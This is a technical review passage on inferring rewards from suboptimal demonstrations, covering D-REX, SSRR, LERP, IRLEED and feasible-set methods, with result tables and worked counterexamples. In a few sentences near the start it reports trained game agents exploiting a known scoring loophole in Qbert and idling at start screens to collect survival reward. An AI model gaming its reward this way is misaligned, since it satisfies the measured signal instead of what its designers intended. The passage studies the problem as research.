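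The table shows the true returns of the final policies. The D-REX figures are the best of three training runs, each averaged over 20 trials. The last column is for a PPO agent that received a reward of 1 at every step.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,072.0 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 | not tested |
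| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Qbert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.8 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. But on Beam Rider, Breakout and Qbert, an agent trained with the constant reward also did, because players who survive longer in these games tend to score more. Success on these three games is therefore weak evidence that D-REX learned what the demonstrator wanted. The results on Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, since an agent can survive indefinitely there without scoring.

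The Qbert score is the least informative. As with T-REX, the policy exploited a loophole, this time a known one that gives almost unlimited points.

On Pong, optimising D-REX's learned reward produced a policy that scored −9.5, far below the demonstrations' average of 3.7 and the 8.6 scored by the clone D-REX started with. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because returns fell with noise in Pong as in the other games. The learned reward may have favoured long games, as T-REX's reward for Pong did. For Atari, D-REX also passes its reward through a function that makes the reward positive at every step, which favours longer games regardless of the labels.

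In other games too, the learned reward functions often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents waited at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four runs in which the agent did nothing and ranking them below all the others. They acknowledge that this adds some knowledge about the task and that doing nothing may be the best policy in very risky situations.

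### Why the loss ignores how much noise was added

Even if every label is right, D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this distorts the reward. They consider three runs with increasing noise and inferred returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the loss is smallest when

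r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

Raising r₂ makes the label "run 1 is better than run 2" less probable and the label "run 2 is better than run 3" more probable. The two effects balance when r₂ is halfway between r₁ and r₃. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same inferred returns as levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, even though 1% noise may do almost no harm.

The theorem omits the condition that r₁ and r₃ are fixed, but the proof relies on it. Without it, no finite returns minimize the loss. Inferred returns of 2, 1 and 0 give a total loss of 0.75 over the three pairs, and returns of 20, 10 and 0 give 0.00009. Returns of 1,000, 990 and 0 are far from evenly spaced but give an even lower loss. Any spacing in the right order can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero if the returns are large enough. The spacing that training produces therefore depends on whatever keeps the returns small, such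 as a penalty on large network weights or stopping training early.

The theorem also treats each run's return as a number that the learner can set freely, whereas D-REX has to compute it from the states in the run. If runs with 0% and 1% noise pass through nearly the same states, no reward can give them very different returns, so D-REX gets some information about the spacing of returns from the runs. Chen and colleagues' objection is strongest when a little noise visibly changes a run but hardly affects how well it performs the task.

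### The right order with the wrong spacing

Suppose a walking robot's true reward is its distance minus 0.1 times its wobble. A little noise makes the robot wobble, and a lot of noise also halves the distance.

| Run | Distance, wobble | True return | Inferred return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20, 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A little noise | 20, 1 | 19.9 | 10 |
| A lot of noise | 10, 1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| New policy | 25, 1 | 24.9 | 15 |

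The noise levels rank the first three runs correctly. The first two differ only in wobble, by one unit, and the second and third differ only in distance, by ten units. Equal spacing makes these differences equally important, so the learner infers weights of 1 for distance and −10 for wobble. It then rejects the new policy, which is truly better than all three runs.

The ends don't have to be fixed. If the learner can choose any weights up to some maximum size, raising that maximum makes the best fit approach the same ratio, because the smaller of the two differences dominates the loss.

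The inferred reward passes the demonstration test and gives both weights the right sign. It also leads to an improvement if the robot can walk further without wobbling more. But every change that gains between 0.1 and 10 units of distance per extra unit of wobble lowers the inferred return, although it raises the true return. If the robot walks 25 units with a wobble of 1, switching to 20 units without wobble is a reversal, because it raises the inferred return by 5 and lowers the true return by 4.9. With the true spacing, a gap of 0.1 followed by a gap of 10, the learner would have inferred the correct weights.

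### When noise improves performance

A wrong order does more damage. Suppose that without noise, a robot's clone walks into a corner and stays there, covering 2 metres. With 50% noise, random actions free it and it covers 8 metres. With 100% noise, it wanders for 4 metres. D-REX ranks the 2-metre run first, the 8-metre run second and the 4-metre run last. If the reward is a weight times the distance, the best fit to the three pairwise labels has a weight of −0.15 per metre, so a robot that optimises this reward stays still.

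In the wobble example, walking further still raised the inferred return, and only the trade-off between distance and wobble was wrong. Here the learner gets the sign of distance's effect wrong, and better information about spacing wouldn't help while the labels stay the same.

Brown and colleagues ran into this problem in Atari games, where cloned policies without noise often got stuck. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone that never does so can't score again. They therefore set the lowest noise level for Atari at 2% instead of zero. In the robot example, dropping the run without noise leaves one pair, which is in the right order and gives distance a positive weight, but someone has to notice that the clone is stuck to know that the run should be dropped.

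### Estimating the curve with SSRR

Chen and colleagues propose to estimate how quickly performance falls instead of assuming equal steps. They trained agents on five Atari games and five robot tasks, added noise, and fitted the resulting noise-performance curves with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with four parameters:

return(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

Here k sets the curve's steepness, x₀ the position of its steepest part, c its height, and y₀ its vertical position. The curve's mean R², the share of the variation it explains, was 0.996. D-REX's assumption, which amounts to a straight line when the noise levels are evenly spaced, gave a mean R² of 0.812.

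This comparison somewhat favours the sigmoid. The Atari curves had only five noise levels, and a function with four free parameters will almost always fit five points that form a smooth slope. The robot curves are a better test because they had 20 levels. The agents in these experiments had also finished training, whereas D-REX adds noise to clones of mediocre demonstrators, whose curves may look different.

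Chen and colleagues' method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), can't measure the curve directly because the true reward is unknown. It starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which jointly trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a reward to distinguish the policy's behavior from them. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with AIRL's reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward so that each run's total matches the sigmoid's value at that run's noise level. If the sigmoid is at 95 for 10% noise, every run with 10% noise gets a target of 95, even if AIRL's reward scored one of them at 70 and another at 110.

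The spacing now depends on AIRL's reward. In the wobble example, an initial reward with weights of 1 and −10 would give the three runs returns of 20, 10 and 0, and SSRR would reproduce the error. A sigmoid also can't rise and then fall, so it can't describe the performance of a clone that needs some noise to get unstuck. To make the initial reward more reliable, Chen and colleagues developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during AIRL's training so that the reward is learned from a wider range of behaviour.

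One experiment compared SSRR and D-REX on three robot tasks, using noisy runs of policies trained with behavioral cloning, AIRL and Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the correlation between learned and true reward, averaged over five trials.

| Task | Cloning: SSRR | Cloning: D-REX | AIRL: SSRR | AIRL: D-REX | Noisy-AIRL: SSRR | Noisy-AIRL: D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.883 | 0.845 | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
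| Hopper | −0.050 | −0.023 | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Ant | 0.649 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.335 | 0.970 | 0.199 |

D-REX as published uses cloning, so its correlations are the 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621 given in the paper's results section. The introduction instead gives 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621. The 0.797 comes from applying D-REX's loss to AIRL's runs, and 0.854 looks like a misprint of 0.845. The abstract's figure of about 0.75 for earlier work matches the average of the introduction's figures, but the average for D-REX as published is 0.48.

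The table also shows the effects of the loss and the runs separately. On Hopper, replacing cloning with Noisy-AIRL raised D-REX's correlation from −0.023 to 0.880, and switching to SSRR's loss added only 0.06 more. Both methods failed on Hopper with cloned runs. On Ant, the loss made a large difference with Noisy-AIRL's runs (0.970 against 0.199) and almost none with cloned runs. Better spacing therefore helped a lot in one case, but the source of the runs often mattered more.

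The next table shows the true returns of policies trained on the learned rewards.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

SSRR's policies scored 76% to 110% more than D-REX's, but D-REX still beat the best demonstration on all three tasks. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five rewards correlated best with the true reward. A user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't make that choice.

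They also changed Hopper and Ant so that a run continues after the robot falls over. If a fall ends the run, the true return depends almost entirely on how long the run lasts, so the return from any constant positive reward correlates almost perfectly with it. A high correlation between learned and true returns on the unmodified tasks may therefore mean only that the learned return increases with the length of the run.

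Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five human demonstrations. The learned policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, with 14% more downward acceleration, their measure of topspin. These are averages over ten successful strokes, and the policy succeeded 75% of the time.

### Weighting pairs by their difference in noise

LERP, a method by Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, keeps D-REX's pairwise labels but takes the size of the noise difference into account. If run i has more noise than run j, LERP models the probability that j is better as

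σ((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / √(ln εᵢ − ln εⱼ))

where σ is the logistic function and R a run's inferred return. The divisor is 0.83 for noise levels of 5% and 10%, but only 0.23 for levels of 90% and 95%. LERP therefore expects the same increase in noise to do more harm to a nearly clean policy than to one that is already mostly random. For three runs with noise levels of 5%, 10% and 95% whose ends are fixed 10 apart, the loss puts the middle run 3.9 below the best one, where D-REX would put it 5 below.

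Huo and colleagues derive the divisor from an upper bound on the difference in value between two noise levels. The real difference can be anywhere below that bound, so the formula is still an assumption about the shape of the curve, and the same formula is used for every task. The formula is also undefined for runs without noise, since ln 0 is minus infinity, but the robot experiments included a noise level of zero.

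LERP's policies outperformed D-REX's on all five robot tasks and on six of the seven Atari games tested (all except Qbert). Huo and colleagues also measured how well the learned rewards predicted true returns, both on the noisy runs and on unseen runs by a better agent. Each cell below gives D-REX's figure first, then LERP's.

| Task | Correlation, noisy runs | Correlation, better runs | Return of final policy |
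|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.900 / 0.907 | 0.791 / 0.899 | 908.0 / 1,106.8 |
| Hopper | 0.987 / 0.990 | −0.909 / −0.624 | 1,541.1 / 2,808.6 |
| Ant | 0.950 / 0.954 | 0.952 / 0.963 | 394.8 / 612.7 |
| Walker2d | 0.944 / 0.949 | −0.069 / −0.122 | 1,493.9 / 1,825.7 |
| Humanoid | 0.449 / 0.473 | 0.877 / 0.964 | 436.8 / 633.7 |

On Hopper, both rewards ranked the noisy runs almost perfectly but tended to rank the better runs in the wrong order. A researcher who checked only the noisy runs would have missed this error. Yet both policies did well, and LERP's earned almost three times the clone's return of 973.2. On Ant, the rewards correlated strongly with the true returns on both sets of runs, but both policies did worse than the clone, which earned 697.4. A reward's accuracy on a set of good runs therefore does not reliably predict how well the resulting policy will perform, because the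 optimiser can find behaviour that differs from those runs.

Huo and colleagues also tried a simpler weight based on the difference between noise levels, but no single weight was best for every task. The simpler weight did worse than the logarithmic one on the better runs in four of the five tasks, but on Walker2d it reached a correlation of 0.421, against LERP's −0.122.

### Other ways to obtain worse runs

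Random actions have limitations even when the spacing is right. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, a follow-up to SSRR, that noise does little harm if it falls in unimportant moments, such as while a robot is idle. Noise also can't produce the worst behaviour. If the goal is to run forward, a random policy stays roughly in place, whereas a really bad one runs backwards.

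They instead weakened the imitation learner. They trained several AIRL policies, giving each fewer demonstrations, a smaller network, or a stronger penalty on large network weights. They labelled the more restricted policies as worse and then continued as in SSRR.

| Source of worse runs | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 572.8 | 0.941 | 955.9 |
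| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968.3 | 0.816 | 943.9 |
| Stronger weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,021.6 | 0.741 | 951.5 |
| Random actions (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The correlations are averages over five trials, and the returns come from the reward with the best correlation. The SSRR returns match those in the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison between methods is rough.

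On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty gave 2.8 times SSRR's return. On Ant, all three alternatives fell below the average demonstration, which earned 1,297.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that lower correlations may be the reason, but correlation alone doesn't explain the failures. On HalfCheetah, two rewards with nearly identical correlations, 0.936 and 0.941, led to returns of 572.8 and 2,853, and the first return is below that task's average demonstration of 803.4.

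The labels were sometimes wrong as well. In discussing why the weight penalty worked on one task but not the other, Chen and colleagues report that AIRL performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10, yet the method labelled the policy with a penalty of 100 as the worst. They conclude that no single way of making a policy worse is likely to suit every task.

Ranking an agent's runs by when it produced them during training requires neither cloning a policy nor adding noise. When T-REX experiments ranked a PPO agent's runs this way, the final policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets of robot demonstrations. In four of them, it also beat the policy that Brown and colleagues had trained with the true ranking. On the third HalfCheetah stage, for example, it covered 154.67 units of distance, compared with 143.40 for the policy trained with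 the true ranking, although its results varied far more between runs. It failed to beat the best demonstration only on the second Ant stage, where it covered 1.28 units. The true ranking also failed there, so the time order was not the only problem.

This approach assumes that the demonstrator improves with practice, and it needs recordings made during that improvement. Like D-REX, it uses only the order of the runs, so a large early improvement counts the same as a small later one. A reinforcement learning agent improves because its training is designed to raise the true return. But a person may stop improving, or get tired towards the end of a session, which makes the order of their runs uninformative or wrong.

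Nearly all the demonstrators in these experiments were partly trained agents. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tested how T-REX copes with poorer demonstrations by keeping only the best or worst 60% to 90% of each set, and compared it with MinSubFI, a satisficing method, which aims for acceptable performance instead of the best possible. On a simple pole-balancing task, both methods still beat the best demonstrations as demonstration quality fell. On the other tasks, MinSubFI tended to hold up better, except on HalfCheetah, where T-REX did exceptionally well. With human demonstrations of a simulated moon landing, MinSubFI clearly outperformed the imitation baselines, which appeared unable to learn the task.

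## Combining demonstrators of different skill

D-REX has to degrade a policy to get runs of different quality. Many data sets already contain such runs because several people supplied the demonstrations. These data sets usually record who produced each run, but not how skilled that person is.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that if a learner fits a maximum-entropy reward to pooled runs and ignores who produced each one, the fitted policy only matches the average demonstrator when each supplies the same number of runs. An expert among nine novices then counts for a tenth of the result.

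### One inverse temperature per demonstrator

The usual remedy is to assume that all demonstrators share one reward and to fit a separate inverse temperature, β, for each. Suppose an expert with a β of 5 and a novice with a β of 0.5 both value a unit of speed at 1 and a unit of safety at 2. Both choose between options that differ by one unit of speed, but only the novice chooses between options that differ by one unit of safety.

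| Choice | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the faster option | 99.3% | 62.2% |
| Picks the safer option | not observed | 73.1% |

If the learner pools equal numbers of speed choices from the novice and the expert, the faster option wins 80.8% of the time. With a β of 1, the learner wrongly ranks speed above safety, at 1.44 to 1.00. A learner with separate inverse temperatures can use the novice's log-odds, 0.5 for speed and 1.0 for safety, to infer that safety is worth twice as much. The expert's choices then fit a β ten times the novice's.

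The remedy needs the overlap on speed because choice data determine only the products of β and value. The remedy also doesn't help if one person's β varies between situations.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports that wrong assumptions about demonstrators' expertise led to wrong estimates of their preferences, and vice versa. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that assuming too high a β is particularly harmful and that estimating β from the data avoids this. Estimating β also helped with many systematic biases, which a Boltzmann model with a fitted β could approximate.

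Some methods keep the idea that less skilled people choose more randomly, but change the formula. ILEED, the method in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), lets each person's expertise vary with the state. *REALM* (2026) applies a similar model to language model fine-tuning. It treats each annotator's label as a mixture of the best answer and a uniformly random guess, and estimates the mixture without any quality labels.

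### IRLEED: a personal bias as well as personal noise

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, also allows for errors that aren't random. Demonstrator i acts on the reward r + bᵢ, where r is the shared true reward and bᵢ is a personal bias, and follows the maximum causal entropy model with a personal inverse temperature, βᵢ. Training repeatedly predicts each demonstrator's behaviour and adjusts three sets of parameters:

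- The bias bᵢ moves to close the gap between that person's observed and predicted feature counts.
- The shared reward moves to close a weighted sum of these gaps, in which demonstrators with a higher β count for more.
- βᵢ rises if the person's real runs score higher under r + bᵢ than the predicted ones, and falls if they score lower.

The data can't determine the shared reward uniquely, because only the sums r + bᵢ affect the predictions. Suppose one demonstrator appears to value a feature at 3 and another at −1. A shared value of 3 with biases of 0 and −4 fits exactly as well as a shared value of −1 with biases of 4 and 0. Even a shared reward of zero fits. In the neural-network version, Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large squared biases. If both inverse temperatures are fixed at 1, the penalty is smallest when the shared value is 1, the average of the two. With one demonstrator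 at 3 and four at −1, it is smallest at their average, −0.2. The penalty works well if the biases roughly cancel, but a bias that most demonstrators share ends up in the shared reward.

The simulated tests gave IRLEED favourable conditions, because the demonstrators' biases were random and independent. In a small grid world with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policy improved on plain maximum entropy by 30.3% on average over 121 combinations of noise and bias. The advantage was largest for demonstrators with strong biases and little noise. In one example, the demonstrators visited a corner more often than its true reward justified. Plain maximum entropy overestimated that corner's reward, and IRLEED largely corrected the error.

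Two control tasks used three biased demonstrators each. The table gives returns as a multiple of the best demonstrator's return. This version of IRLEED builds on IQ-Learn, which treats all demonstrations as coming from one source.

| Task and noise | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, noisy | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Cartpole, not noisy | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
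| Lunar Lander, not noisy | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases. But the demonstrators had the kind of bias and noise that the method assumes, so the tests show little about other kinds of error.

The harder Atari tests combined runs from a trained agent with recordings of skilled human players. The recordings' frame rate and colours differed from the simulator's. IRLEED made better use of the mixed data than IQ-Learn, scoring 910 against 755 on Space Invaders and 9,336 against 8,182 on Qbert. But both methods scored far below the demonstrations, so IRLEED did not extrapolate. The agent's demonstrations averaged 1,285 on Space Invaders and 14,760 on Qbert, and the humans' averaged 1,801 and 17,340.

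Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than the plain method, and they examined the recovered rewards only in the grid world.

### How weak demonstrators outvote a good one

Kim and colleagues construct a case in which separate inverse temperatures lead to a reversal. There is one decision with two actions. A good demonstrator picks the worse action with a small probability δ, and m weak demonstrators always pick it. The learner fixes the inverse temperatures in advance, at β₁ for the good demonstrator and β₂ for the weak ones, and infers the difference in value, x, between the better action and the worse one. If everyone supplies the same amount of data, the log-likelihood is proportional to

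L(x) = (1 − δ) ln σ(β₁x) + δ ln σ(−β₁x) + m ln σ(−β₂x)

The log of the logistic function σ has a slope of ½ at zero, so the slope of L at x = 0 is

½ [(1 − 2δ) β₁ − m β₂]

L has a single peak. If the slope at zero is negative, the peak lies at a negative x, and the learner prefers the worse action. The preference therefore reverses exactly when

m β₂ > (1 − 2δ) β₁

Suppose β₁ is 5, β₂ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The right side is 4, so more than 8 weak demonstrators are enough.

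| Weak demonstrators | Inferred difference in value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.04 |
| 20 | −0.60 |

A low β₂ reduces each weak demonstrator's weight but doesn't eliminate it, so for any fixed positive values of β, enough weak demonstrators will outweigh the good one.

However, these weak demonstrators are systematically wrong, not noisy in the Boltzmann sense. If one action were better by 0.44, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a β of 0.5 would pick it 55% of the time. The chance that 20 such demonstrators, choosing once each, would all pick the worse action is about 1 in 11 million. Demonstrators who pick the better action more than half the time make the slope at zero more positive, so no number of them can cause a reversal. The preference reverses in the example because the model treats systematic error as mere unreliability. Even if the weak demonstrators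 picked the better action 40% of the time, more than 40 of them would reverse the preference.

Fitting the inverse temperatures makes the result in this example worse. Suppose the learner fits a non-negative β for each person and there is only one weak demonstrator. If the learner infers that the good demonstrator's usual action is better, it has to treat the weak demonstrator as random, and the best log-likelihood is −1.02. If it infers the opposite, it can treat the weak demonstrator as a perfect expert and the good one as random, for a log-likelihood of −0.69. The second explanation fits better because the weak demonstrator is more consistent.

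Kim and colleagues analyse a learner that has no bias terms for individual demonstrators, so their proof doesn't cover IRLEED. A bias term could explain the weak demonstrators' behaviour, but so could a bias in the good demonstrator.

Allowing a negative inverse temperature creates the same ambiguity. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) study comparisons by several judges and replace each judge's β with a trust value that can be positive, zero or negative. A judge who is reliably wrong gets a negative value, which turns their answers into useful evidence. But reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust values leaves every prediction unchanged. Training starts with a reward of zero and equal trust, so the majority determines the direction. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.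 If most judges are reliably wrong, training favours the wrong direction.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that all demonstrators mix the same optimal and suboptimal behaviour in different proportions. Differences between demonstrators help to separate the two kinds of behaviour, but don't show which one is optimal. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert about a few actions, and say that a single query is enough to resolve the ambiguity. In simulations where each demonstrator acted optimally only 5% to 15% of the time, their method performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal demonstrations. The simulated demonstrators all shared one kind of suboptimal behaviour, as the model assumes.

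### A ranking without the decisive comparison

Kim and colleagues give a second example for ranking methods such as T-REX. Of three actions, A, B and C, only A has any true value. A good demonstrator always picks A, two mediocre demonstrators pick A 1% of the time and B otherwise, and a bad demonstrator always picks C. The learner is given three correct comparisons, which rank the good demonstrator and each mediocre one above the bad one. The learner then fits a Bradley-Terry model with nonnegative rewards that sum to 1.

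The best fit gives B a reward of 1 and the other two actions a reward of 0. Two comparisons support a high reward for B and only one supports a high reward for A, so the learner assigns its whole reward budget to B. Optimising this reward means always choosing B, which has no value.

The example depends on both the missing comparison and the fixed budget. Without the budget, the learner could raise the rewards of A and B together, and the data wouldn't determine which is better. If we add one comparison in which the good demonstrator beats a mediocre one, the fit gives A about 0.89 and B about 0.11, even with the budget. T-REX normally compares every pair in a ranked list, so it would include this comparison. The risk is greater when every comparison is against an obviously bad reference, as in the earlier chain that linked two good items through much worse ones.

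### Keeping every reward the demonstrators allow

A learner can keep the feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with what it knows about the demonstrators, instead of fitting only the most probable reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, with a known limit on how far they fall short of optimal performance. A weaker expert narrows the set most when they act differently from the optimal expert but perform almost as well, because the actions on which they differ then can't be much worse.

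Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. They describe a policy by its occupancy d, the discounted share of time it spends on each state and action. These shares add up to 1, so r · d is an average reward per step. The shortfall of d under a reward r is

S(r, d) = max r · d′ − r · d

where the maximum runs over all possible occupancies d′. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a bound εₖ on the shortfall. The learner keeps every reward that satisfies S(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for all demonstrators. These conditions are linear, so standard methods can search the set efficiently.

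In the two-action example, suppose the bounds are 0.1 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the weak ones. If the better action's reward is higher by x, the good demonstrator's shortfall is 0.1x, which is within the bound because x can't exceed 1. If the worse action's reward is higher by y, the shortfall is 0.9y, so y can be at most 0.11. The set therefore contains all differences from −0.11 to 1. A bound of 1 excludes nothing, so adding a thousand weak demonstrators would leave the set unchanged. In general, a new demonstrator never enlarges the set, and shrinks it exactly when some remaining reward would put that person's shortfall above their bound.

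Two theorems limit how far the rewards in the set can be from the right ones. Both assume that the declared bounds allow every reward the learner is meant to recover. Let d* be the occupancy of the truly optimal policy, and let G be its largest shortfall under any reward in the set.

The first applies if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal:

G ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

The minimum is over all mixtures of the demonstrators, where d is the mixture's occupancy and ε is its average declared bound. The term ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. In the two-action example, the good demonstrator alone gives a limit of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while the true G is 0.11.

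The second theorem relies on coverage. It concludes that G ≤ δ, where δ is now a tolerance, if the demonstrators rule out every reward r̃ with S(r̃, d*) > δ in the following way. For each such r̃, there must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, with

(r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) > 0 and εₖ − δ ≤ S(r′, dₖ) ≤ εₖ

Under r′, demonstrator k is within δ of the declared bound. Moving from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal policy's lead over k, which pushes k past the bound and excludes r̃. No single demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, but under each bad reward at least one must do worse than the true optimum. A mistake that all demonstrators share can violate this condition, because all of them score above the true optimum under a reward for that mistake.

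The theorems don't guarantee that a policy trained on one of these rewards will behave well. G measures how well the true reward's optimal policy scores under the inferred reward, but a user needs to know how well the inferred reward's optimal policy scores under the true one. In the two-action example, a reward difference of −0.11 gives a small G, yet a policy that optimises this reward always picks the worse action. The same problem arises whenever every declared bound is above zero. The set then contains a scaled-down copy of every possible reward, including the negative of the true one, because every policy is almost optimal under an almost constant reward.

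### The grid-world and language-model tests

Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Demonstrators ignored any portals they didn't know. In one series, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

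| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Growing skill: first only | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing skill: all 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each: first only | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each: all 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

No demonstrator in the last row was skilled. At each portal, 19 of the 20 walked past, and maximum entropy treated the majority's behaviour as evidence of what they wanted.

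The comparison is limited because the baseline used a β of 1 for every demonstrator and the experiment didn't include IRLEED. The measure also favours uninformative rewards, since a constant reward would score a perfect 0. Measuring the true return of policies trained on the inferred rewards would have been a better test of extrapolation.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a list of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate was how often the model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, the win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. With maximum entropy, it averaged 0.323, so the model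 scored the wrong answer higher about two times out of three.

Part of this difference may arise because the feasible-set method had information that maximum entropy lacked. It was also given a baseline answer, known to be bad, in which every tool name was "unknown", which is exactly the demonstrators' characteristic mistake.

### Choosing a reward and setting the bounds

The learner still has to pick one reward from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the average demonstrator the largest lead over a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse. If there is no natural baseline, they suggest a uniformly random policy.

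Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, discuss other options for a single expert. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set is often too optimistic, while minimising the worst possible loss can be too cautious and hard to compute. They favour averaging over the set, but show that a common way of weighting the rewards makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data, and they derive weights that avoid this.

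The choice of rule can determine the direction of the reward. The table shows the result of each rule in the two-action example with one good demonstrator and one weak one.

| Rule | Chosen difference in value | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lead over a random policy | −0.11 | Always the worse action |
| Largest lead over a policy that always picks the worse action | 1 | Always the better action |
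| Plain average of the set | 0.44 | Always the better action |
| Smallest worst-case loss | none | The better action 90% of the time |

The random baseline fails because the two demonstrators together pick the better action only 45% of the time, less often than chance. The feasible-set method therefore reverses with a single weak demonstrator, whereas the likelihood fit with β fixed at 5 and 0.5 reversed only with nine weak demonstrators. The feasible-set method's advantage depends on a baseline that is worse than the demonstrators.

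The declared bounds are the other weak point, because someone has to know how far each demonstrator falls short under a reward that nobody has yet inferred, and on the scale that the method uses. Loose bounds exclude little, while bounds that are too tight may exclude the true reward. For example, if someone declares a bound of 0.05 for the weak demonstrator, who always picks the worse action, the set shrinks to differences between −0.11 and 0.05, and its average is negative.

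When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Validation needs a measure of success other than the inferred reward. Monitoring violations alone may not reveal wrong bounds, because a constant reward satisfies any set of bounds.

Adding a comparison with a minimum margin helps with both problems. If someone knows that the good demonstrator outperforms the weak one by at least 0.1, the difference in value must be at least 0.11, which excludes every reward that favours the worse action. If the mistaken bound of 0.05 is also imposed, no reward remains, so the user can tell that one of the declarations is wrong.

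## Recognising systematic errors that a noise model treats as preferences

The weak demonstrators in the two-action example always picked the worse action, and with enough of them a Boltzmann learner inferred a preference for it. Many human errors are systematic too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A learner that assumes random error can't distinguish her from a student who wanted to finish even later.

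### Errors that scatter and errors that lean

Random errors push the demonstrator in different directions, so the demonstrator still chooses the better option most often. A systematic error pushes the same way every time. It does little damage while it is weaker than the preference it opposes, but once it is stronger, the demonstrator chooses the worse option most often. For example, a driver who keeps missing the motorway exit they want to take appears to prefer staying on the motorway. More data averages out random errors, but it makes a learner more certain that a systematic error is a preference.

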